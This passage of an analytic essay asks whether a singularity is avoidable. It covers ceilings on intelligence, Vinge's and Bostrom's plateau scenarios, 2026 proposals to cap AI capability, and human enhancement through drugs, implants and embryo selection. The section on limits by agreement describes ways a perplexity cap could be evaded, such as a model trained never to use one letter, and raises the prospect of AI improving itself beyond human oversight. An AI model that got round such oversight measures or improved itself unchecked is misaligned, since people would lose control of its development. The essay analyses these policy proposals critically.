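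A higher upper limit on intelligence makes the last part of the rise steeper. The rows of the table differ only in this limit, and each covers the same ninefold gain.

| Ceiling | Fastest growth rate | Time from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 per cent a year | 13 years |
| 100 | 250 per cent a year | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 2,500 per cent a year | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | 25,000 per cent a year | 5 days |

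Suppose 1 is the level of the best human minds. If the ceiling is 2, ability grows by at most 5 per cent a year and takes about nine years to rise by half, which is too slow to count as a singularity. A ceiling therefore rules out a singularity in practice only if it is near the human level. Even a ceiling of 10 would prevent one only because the feedback in this example is fairly weak. If the feedback were a hundred times stronger, ability would climb from 1 to 9 in seven weeks.

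### The singularity as an inflexion point

The best-known curve with a ceiling is the logistic curve. Sandberg applies it to knowledge, on the assumption that the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts and that the remaining ones get harder to find:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here X is what people know, K is everything they could know and r sets the speed of growth. Knowledge grows almost exponentially at first. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K, and keeps slowing after that. Sandberg credits the idea that this point is the singularity to the Extropian FAQ and the forecaster Theodore Modis.

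*Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg 2011) describes the whole transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one as "historically very brief". Its length depends on the early growth rate. The climb from a tenth of K to nine-tenths takes a little over six of the initial doubling times. If knowledge first doubles every 15 years, the figure in the transhumanists' FAQ, the climb lasts about 95 years. That is brief in the history of the species but longer than most lives, so a person could accept both this kind of singularity and More's surge. If knowledge first doubled every month, the climb would take about six months.

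The inflexion point is also a strange place to put a break in history. Knowledge grows fastest there, but nothing else happens, and people still have as much left to discover as they already know. They also could not easily see the point coming. When knowledge reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a doubling time that began at 15 years has lengthened only to about 17, and ordinary fluctuations in the data could hide that change.

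### How far above people the natural limits lie

The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can gain resources. Sandberg points out that the volume of a sphere expanding at that speed grows only as the cube of time. After a century it would be growing by about 3 per cent a year, and after a thousand years by 0.3 per cent. Exponential growth in matter and energy must therefore end eventually, but a civilisation that reached this limit after a century would already have thousands of stars.

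There is even more room to increase storage. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information a system of a given size and energy can hold. Sandberg puts it at about 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even at ten bits per synapse, it would store about 10¹⁶ bits, so the limit is about 10²⁷ times higher.

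Energy is a tighter constraint. By Landauer's principle, a computer at body temperature must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit it erases. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for almost 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If each calculation erased 100 bits, a perfectly efficient computer could perform over 3,000 times as many on the same power. A large data centre can draw millions of times more power than the brain, and a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle escape the limit.

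None of these figures measures intelligence, since a computer with a huge memory or a fast processor can still run a stupid program. Engineers will also meet problems with heat and manufacturing long before they reach the physical limits. But the limits set by these practical problems rise as technology improves, and the physical limits are much too high to keep a rise in intelligence gradual.

Some problems stay hard for any mind, and on these the limit on performance can lie close to human ability. In the worst cases, each item added to a problem doubles the work, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Humans can already do some other tasks perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better at them. For example, a careful child can play noughts and crosses without making a mistake.

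Worst-case difficulty often matters less than it seems to, because people rarely need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest delivery route through thousands of towns can take an enormous amount of computation, but planners routinely find routes within a few per cent of the shortest. A superintelligence could likewise find good approximate answers to many hard problems, but it would gain little from being cleverer where people already come within a few per cent of the best possible result. This kind of limit would prevent a singularity only if designing better minds were such a task, and nobody has shown that it is.

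A finite supply of discoverable facts would be the hardest limit to locate, because nobody knows how large the supply is. Ideas have been getting harder to find, as one would expect near a limit, but this would also happen if the supply were endless and people took the easiest ideas first. A limit on facts would not limit intelligence, because two minds could know all the same physics and still differ greatly in what they could do with it, and because mathematics has infinitely many theorems. Sandberg adds that other kinds of value might keep growing after knowledge levels off.

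### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge took the possibility of a ceiling seriously enough to write several futures around it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, gave an audience of computing professionals four scenarios, three of which followed from different things that could happen to the exponential growth of hardware. If it collapsed, computers would disappear. If it continued for long enough, there would be a singularity. If it levelled off, the result would be "Legacy Software Forever", a world in which programmers either dig through old code or reinvent it. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after such a levelling-off. (The fourth scenario, in which computers enforce the law everywhere, did not depend on a hardware curve.)

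Software causes the plateau, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) explained how it could also stop hardware progress. As large software projects keep failing, customers have less reason to buy faster machines, manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stalls because scientists lack better computers. Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate, so people have excellent entertainment and vast databases that they cannot properly use. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

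He then looked tens of thousands of years ahead and described three possible sequels:

- **A Return to MADness:** the nuclear standoff of the Cold War comes back, and environmental stress makes it more dangerous.
- **The Golden Age:** population declines peacefully, everyone enjoys a high standard of living and people have thousands of years to catch up on insights they missed while technology was changing too fast.
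- **The Wheel of Time:** disasters bring civilisation down again and again, and it recovers each time.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, reported that he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. He still considered a singularity the most likely future that was not a catastrophe. He thought it reasonable that even in the Golden Age the species would at some point become "something greater", perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

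These scenarios give little support to transhumanists who expect a rapid rise without a singularity, because machine intelligence stalls below the human level in the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge's barrier has also turned out to be weaker than he feared, because developers now train AI systems instead of writing them line by line. There could still be a barrier at a higher level of intelligence, but it would need a different cause.

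### Bostrom's plateau

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asked more generally whether technology could level off for good. He sorted long-term futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition. A society counts as posthuman if it has any one of several features, such as a life expectancy above 500 years, a population above a trillion, or a large share of people whose cognitive capacities are more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. By this test, the inhabitants of Vinge's Golden Age could become posthuman through long life alone, without any increase in intelligence.

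Bostrom thought it implausible that humanity had reached its final condition just when change was exceptionally fast. The remaining possibility was that technology would advance well beyond the present and then stop short of the posthuman level. He considered three possible causes of such a halt and rejected each.

Bostrom ruled out the laws of nature as a permanent barrier because they appear to permit posthuman forms of life and the technology to create them. He considered technical difficulty a more plausible barrier, but a long series of achievable steps would only delay progress. Progress would stop permanently only if every route depended on some enormously complex system that tolerated no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that software faces a complexity barrier, and Vinge feared the same. Bostrom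 answered that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, all three, which he found unlikely.

The remaining cause was a choice to stop. Enough people would have to want this, every country and underground group would have to comply, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it could also defeat its purpose, because life under a government that used mind control or total surveillance to prevent a posthuman future might itself be different enough from ours to count as posthuman.

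Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau is strong, but it doesn't favour a singularity over a gradual rise. He set timescales aside and drew both a slow and a sudden ascent to the posthuman level. He wrote that for a singularity to occur, the rapid growth of intelligence would also have to last long enough to reach that level. A ceiling moderately above the best human minds could end the growth too early for this and still allow people who are posthuman by his definition.

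His objections to a limit by choice are also much weaker if the limit is temporary. A fifteen-year agreement needs wide support and some means of enforcement, but it doesn't have to bind people for millennia.

### Limits by agreement

In 2026 several groups proposed temporary limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

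Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes's (2026) short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of a limit that companies can raise whenever they judge themselves ready, though it would be less fair if an outside body could refuse permission.

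They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Two of the consequences, as Lorica summarises them, are that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

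Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the non-profit AI Futures Project, examined a simple version of the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In this version, companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. The forecasters thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the cap. A company could also cheat by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, though perhaps not subtler ones.

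They also worried about an "overhang", a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. Suppose researchers make pretraining three times as efficient every year while a cap stops anyone from using the new methods to build a stronger model. After two years, a company that broke the agreement could use a ninefold gain at once, so the cap would have made the last stage of the rise steeper. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in small steps, and Larsen and his co-authors would also restrict research on better training methods. Even without these measures, they favoured the cap because it would gain time and companies might never use the whole overhang at once.

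In July the same organisation had proposed a limit on speed. According to Axios' *First look*, the organisation's researchers want to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers, including a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly and publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said the development would then take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. In Vinge's terms, the plan would replace a hard or fairly fast takeoff with a soft one. Under Wood's definition, which allows a singularity to take up to ten years, the plan might only just avoid one.

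*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by proposing a halt to dangerous advances, with limits on the scale of training, while people keep the AI applications they already have. Its main argument is that developers will not solve alignment in time, but the proposal also appeals to people who worry more about mass unemployment, misuse or conflict between states. If only computing power were limited, algorithms could still improve, and Kaplan credits them with most of the recent progress. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover research as well as large training runs.

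| Proposal | What it would limit | What it would still permit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | How far AI exceeds people | Any AI below the current threshold, and stronger AI once safeguards are ready |
| A cap on perplexity alone | How well pretrained models predict text | Gains from reinforcement learning, and research on better pretraining |
| The AI Futures Project's delay | The pace of development until 2040 | Slow, open scaling by several companies |
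| The 2025 treaty proposal | Dangerous advances and the scale of training | Existing AI applications |

Unlike the other limits, OpenAI's thresholds are relative to people. If AI could be at most ten times as capable as people, and people improved by 2 per cent a year, AI at the limit could also improve by only 2 per cent a year. But if people's abilities included what they can do with AI's help, better AI would make people more capable, which would raise the limit and allow still better AI, so the agreement would contain the kind of feedback loop it was meant to control.

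## Raising human intelligence by drugs, genes and brain implants

If human ability limits AI, that limit would loosen as people became more intelligent. Max More thought that closer integration of humans and machines was the most likely way to reach superintelligence. Whether enhancing people could lead to a singularity depends on how much each method raises intelligence and how soon enhanced people could improve the methods.

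### Tools, networks and AI partners

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the United States Air Force, treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use as a single system. A year later, Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs and solve it. This doesn't require changing the brain. Engelbart reasoned that people learn about the world and act on it through limited sensory and motor channels, so anything that makes this exchange easier makes the whole system more capable. To show the opposite effect, he tied a pencil to a brick, which slowed writing. He argued that commerce and government would have developed very differently if people could only write that slowly.

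Vinge counted such work as a route to the singularity. His 1993 essay lists projects that computer science departments could have started at once, such as networks that make a team more effective than its members and programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer than pure AI, but he could not. Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so he feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" and thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

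He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. An online tournament allowed such teams in 2005, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had computers of their own. The amateurs won because they were better at directing the programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 758 management consultants, some of whom were randomly given access to the language model GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 per cent, and those above average by 17 per cent. On a problem chosen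 to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these figures understate what a person with AI can now produce. The uneven gains may matter more, because a tool that helps weaker workers most is least useful to the top performers who design the next generation of tools.

As AI models improve, more of a human–AI team's ability comes from the machine. In *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one reader raised this objection to the idea of superintelligent human–AI organisations. Another replied that a human with an AI would beat the AI alone, because the AI would have large gaps in some domains. Human–AI teams had that advantage in chess in 2005 but later lost it. Once the advantage is gone, a person's output can keep rising only as fast as AI improves,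 so working with AI gives no separate reason to expect a gradual rise.

### Drugs and implants

Drugs have small effects on cognition in healthy adults. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Roberts, Jones and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials of three prescription stimulants. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations overall. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear benefit. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the gains would be about three and two points. This conversion is loose because the trials tested abilities such as attention and recall instead of IQ, and did so while the drug was active.

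In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that any drug could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence. The brain depends on a delicate balance among many processes, especially during embryonic development, so adding a chemical to an adult brain is unlikely to improve it much. Better nutrition helps more where people lack a nutrient. Adding iodine to salt costs a few cents per person a year and prevents lifelong damage to intelligence in regions where the diet contains too little. Correcting such a deficiency brings people up to the normal range but not beyond it.

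Brain implants have achieved more striking results, but for patients who have lost an ability. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. When he tried to speak, a computer turned his brain activity into text, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It got 97.5 per cent of the words right, and he could converse at about 32 words a minute.

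Ordinary English conversation runs at around 150 words a minute, so for a healthy person the speech implant, at 32 words a minute, would be slower than talking. Even if every word in the full vocabulary were equally likely, the implant would carry only about nine bits a second. Vinge wrote in 1993 that 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million.

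More electrodes will raise the rate, but Bostrom argued that this would not make anyone superintelligent. As *SRG 4* summarises his case, implants carry serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands already work well. The brain probably has other bottlenecks. For instance, a faster connection delivers more text, but the reader still has to understand it. Bostrom also thought it infeasible to download knowledge from one brain into another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

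Vinge anticipated part of this difficulty. He wrote that simply sticking a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain would not work, and suggested installing the grid in an embryo so that the brain could grow around it. He proposed trying this on animals and expected no success in the first years. Even if it worked in humans, the first recipients would need two decades to grow up.

### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

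Genetic selection could have larger effects than drugs. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, most of them only slightly. A polygenic score adds them up, weighting each by how strongly it correlates with test results in large studies. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos and can calculate a score for each from a few of its cells. Parents who want the highest predicted intelligence then choose the top-scoring embryo.

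The expected gain over a random choice is

gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, in IQ points. E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Going from ten embryos to a thousand therefore only about doubles the gain.

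Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used this reasoning to estimate what the method might achieve. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated 10 million couples and set s at 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points, and choosing the best of a hundred gains 18.8. The blogger compared the 11.5-point gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

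The value of 7.5 for s requires a score that predicts IQ very well. Siblings vary only half as much in their genes as the population does, so if a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, then s = 15 × √(R²/2). For s to be 7.5, the score has to explain half of the variation in IQ, which requires complete knowledge of the common variants that affect it. Shulman and Bostrom knew that nobody had such a score in 2014.

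*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested embryo selection with an existing polygenic score for cognitive ability. The score's weights came from a study of about 235,000 people, and it explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 couples, simulated ten embryos for each couple and chose the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points, or about 2.5 with five embryos, the usual number from a cycle of IVF.

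The formula gives nearly the same answers, and it also shows why published estimates differ so much.

| Share of IQ variation the score explains | s | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 per cent (the 2019 score) | 2.2 points | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 14 per cent | 4.0 points | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 33 per cent | 6.1 points | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50 per cent (the 2014 assumption) | 7.5 points | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

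These are averages, and an individual child may turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a future score that explains 15 per cent of the variation, used together with the parents' IQs. If average parents chose the best of ten embryos, the child's expected IQ would be about 106, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 88 to 125. About one in four such children would still have a below-average IQ. The team also studied 28 large families with adult children and found that in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

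Losses during IVF remove much of the expected gain from embryo selection. The best embryo may not survive freezing, and the next best may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients and the best genetic score available in 2016. The expected gain fell from about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

### What companies offer and what critics answer

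Companies did not wait for better scores before selling embryo screening for traits that depend on many genes. According to *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)*, they have sold it since 2019, at first for the risk of conditions such as diabetes and schizophrenia. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that the American start-up Heliospect Genomics was telling prospective clients that its methods could bring a gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025 two more American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began openly selling embryo tests that include predictions of intelligence.

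A predicted gain of six IQ points from embryo selection means little without the number of embryos, because the fewer there are, the more accurate the genetic score has to be. With a hundred embryos, the score has to explain 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence. With ten, it has to explain almost 14 per cent, and with five, 24 per cent.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a genetics blogger, estimates that polygenic scores can explain at most 14 per cent of the variation in intelligence. The figure comes from a study of siblings. Comparisons between families exaggerate the effect of genes on test scores, because children who inherit helpful variants also tend to grow up in favourable homes. A couple's embryos would share a home, so only the differences that genes cause between siblings can help parents choose. *Embryo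 Selection For Intelligence* used estimates from unrelated people, which put the share at 33 per cent or more, and so calculated a maximum gain of about 9 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, instead of 6.

The essay compares the 6 points with the average 8-point difference between two tests that the same person takes a month apart. That is a little unfair, because measurement errors cancel out over a large population while an average gain does not, so a country could benefit from a gain that no parent would notice. The essay's other warning is harder to answer, and comes from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In its data, genetic variants that seemed to raise a child's ability when the child carried them tended to go with lower ability when only the parents did. No one has a good explanation for this, and it may mean that the scores partly measure something other than the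 genetic causes of intelligence.

The dispute is about whether one round of embryo selection adds three IQ points or ten. Either gain is smaller than the typical difference between siblings. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of selection over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

### Ten generations in a laboratory

Gains become much larger if people can repeat the selection. A breeder who picks the best animals in every generation soon has animals unlike any in the original herd, because each generation recombines the variants that the last one selected. Human parents would need centuries for this, but Shulman and Bostrom described a way to do it in a laboratory, which they called iterated embryo selection:

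1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are as large as desired.

In iterated embryo selection, no one is born until the last round, so ten rounds at six months each take five years, while ten ordinary generations take about 250. A table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a gain of less than 65 IQ points for five generations of choosing the best of ten embryos, and less than 130 for ten generations.

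A gain of 130 points is hard to interpret. IQ ranks people against one another on a normal curve, and only about one person in 76 billion would score 200, which is many times more people than are alive. The figure describes how far breeders would have pushed the genetic score, not an ability that anyone has measured. The researchers who built the scores studied people in the ordinary range, and the effects of the variants may not keep adding up far outside it. Bostrom's verbal estimate was more cautious. He thought the average person born this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent person in history.

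The procedure also depends on steps that scientists have not mastered. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article on an effective altruism forum, identifies making sperm and eggs from human stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Researchers have produced fertile mice this way, but Bostrom could report only cells resembling sperm and eggs in humans. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put the first human birth from sperm or eggs made from stem cells in the mid-2030s, but iterated selection would require the conversion to work many times in a row. Each conversion has to reset the chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and errors in this step can cause disease even if the DNA is perfect.

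Repeated crossing among a few founders would also bring harmful recessive variants together. To avoid this, breeders would need many donors or would have to use part of their selection to remove those variants. The children would then be only distantly related to the people who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom expected to put many parents off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of the first set of embryos. Laboratories could then copy the resulting cell lines, so the cost per child might become small.

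Editing genes directly would avoid the repeated crossing, but it requires knowing which variants cause high intelligence, and in most cases geneticists do not. A score can be built from variants that are only associated with it. Each edit would also add very little and could damage the cell. Writing a whole genome from scratch would remove both limits, but the same analysis estimates that this would cost up to $1 billion.

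### Twenty years to grow up

Even a perfect method of improving embryos would not affect research until the children grew up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed five to ten years for gathering the genetic data, ten for a substantial number of parents to take up the method, and 20 to 25 for the children to reach working age. The total is 35 to 45 years, so he expected no significant effect on society before the middle of this century. He thought intelligence would then rise faster as people born with the help of better methods joined the first group.

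Low uptake would also limit the effect on average intelligence. If one-tenth of parents chose the best of ten embryos and their children gained 11.5 IQ points, the most favourable estimate, the average IQ of the next generation would rise by a little over one point, or about half a point per decade. Average scores rose six times as fast during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, without a singularity.

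However, a small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of very intelligent people. About 0.135 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. Among the selected children, the share is about 1.3 per cent if their scores are as spread out as everyone else's. If one-tenth of parents take part, the number of people above 145 therefore nearly doubles, though the average hardly moves. If discoveries depend mostly on such people, even modest selection could speed up science once per generation.

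Public opinion might keep uptake low for some time. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Attitudes can change quickly, as they did towards IVF. Bostrom recalls that a few years before the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, 18 per cent of Americans said they would use IVF themselves, and shortly after the birth 53 per cent did. He expected parents to fear that their children would fall behind and countries to fear becoming "cognitive backwaters". Such competition could lead most parents to use embryo selection within a decade, but any effect on the adult population would still have to wait until their children grew up.

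One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. Another replied that a person could have extraordinary general ability and still lack the time to become an expert in every field. A third imagined a wasp that was better than all other wasps at everything but still could not build a simple computer, let alone a greater mind.

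Neither reply rules out the first few steps. The weakness of the rewritten argument is how long each step takes. If each enhanced generation raises the ability of the next by 10 per cent, and each round takes 25 years, ability rises by 46 per cent after four rounds, or a century. This growth is slow, and Ord's result on fixed generation times excludes a vertical asymptote.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but an adult brain is hard to rebuild. A germline change, made in an egg, sperm or embryo, needs to alter only one cell or a few, and every later cell inherits it. An adult has about 86 billion nerve cells, already connected, and a treatment would have to reach a large share of them without disturbing what the person knows. Bostrom thought such a treatment could only adjust a finished structure, while a change in an embryo can shape the brain as it forms.

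### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, accepts the argument about generations. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) writes that selecting and genetically engineering embryos would take place over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He calls this "a momentous discontinuity, for sure" but "not a Biosingularity". He expects the biointelligence explosion to come from adults who edit their own genes.

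In Pearce's account, people first conquer ageing, so generations lose their importance. Later in the century, "biohackers" begin changing single genes in their own bodies, then clusters of genes, and eventually hundreds. They use stem cells to grow new nerve cells and enlarge their skulls to make room, since an adult's head no longer has to fit through a birth canal. They rely on software for the difficult part, entering their genome, simulating a change, adjusting it and simulating again. Each improvement makes the person better at choosing the next one, and Pearce argues that such exponential growth would be almost unnoticeable at first and then explosive.

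This is the same loop as Good's, with the human body in place of the machine, and each generation could take weeks or months. Pearce also argues that AI would strengthen people instead of replacing them, because enhanced humans could carry narrow AI inside their bodies and brains, so every advance in software would also improve human ability. He believes that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness can do things no program can. If he is wrong, machines could go through the same loop faster because they wouldn't be limited by bodies.

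Pearce's own example shows how difficult self-editing would be. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned faster but also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might add a second variant to reduce the pain, and would then have to consider that variant's other effects. Pearce grants that the number of factors to consider soon grows quickly and that proper long-term trials in humans would take decades, but he expects biohackers to go ahead without them.

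Skipping clinical trials makes each round of enhancement shorter but less informative. Someone who edits three genes and feels sharper a month later cannot tell which edit helped, whether the feeling will last or what the edits will do to them in 20 years. Thousands of people could learn more by sharing their results, but many harms would appear only after years, and a serious mistake could leave a person unable to continue enhancing themselves.

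Pearce's answer is to simulate the effects of genetic changes, but the technology this requires would probably overtake his biological approach. To predict how a new gene will affect someone's reasoning, a program would have to model how billions of cells grow, connect and learn. A simulation that good would come close to being a mind. Its owners could run it faster than a brain, copy it and edit it directly, which is the digital route to superintelligence that Pearce hopes to do without. With poorer simulations, biohackers would have to wait to see what each change did to a living brain, and progress would slow towards the pace of medicine.

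Laboratory-made sperm and eggs are the more credible way to shorten biological generations, because they need no theory of how the brain works. They speed up breeding, but the resulting children still take as long to grow up. If a laboratory started in 2035 and ran ten rounds of breeding, the first children would be born around 2041 and finish their education in the 2060s. Society would then see a single large jump in intelligence, spread over the years in which they began to work. Children born using their improvements to the method would reach adulthood 20 years later at the earliest.

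Such a jump would be sudden for the professions these people entered. Bostrom thought that if a tenth of parents used iterated selection, the result would deserve to be called "posthumanity". It would also give more warning than any other form of superintelligence, because everyone could watch the children grow up.

### Smarter people and the machines they would build

A biological rise in intelligence can stay gradual only if the people it makes smarter do not use their abilities to start a faster one. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that enhancement would not enable people "to keep up with the machines", because the limits of computing hardware lie far beyond those of any brain, however enhanced. He expects smarter people to make faster progress in computer science, which would bring forward the day when machines overtake them.

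He still favours enhancing people first, because he would rather have more competent people in charge of the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was less sure. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) describes iterated selection as perhaps the only way of amplifying intelligence, apart from uploading, with a large enough effect to change the odds of a good outcome from AI. It could raise or lower those odds. A wiser humanity might be more likely to make AI safe. But many people can work on building AI at once, while safety research is harder to divide up, so more talent might speed up AI development more than safety research.

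Both arguments assumed that enhanced people would arrive before the machines, which now looks unlikely. A child born from an embryo selected at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so their forecast would have to be wrong by 25 years for that child to help build it. Even under the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, the child would be only about 13 when it arrived.

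Biological enhancement alone gives transhumanists the strongest case for a large rise in intelligence without a singularity. One round of embryo selection can do no better than the best embryo a couple can produce, and iterated selection can do no better than the best combination of gene variants its donors carry. That second limit may be above the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived, and gene synthesis could later raise it, but each step toward it would take 20 years or more.

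This holds only while biological minds do the leading research. If some people become capable of much better computer science, someone has to persuade or compel them not to build machines that improve faster than children grow up. Bostrom's objection to permanent bans is even stronger here, because the ban would have to restrain people more intelligent than those who wrote it.
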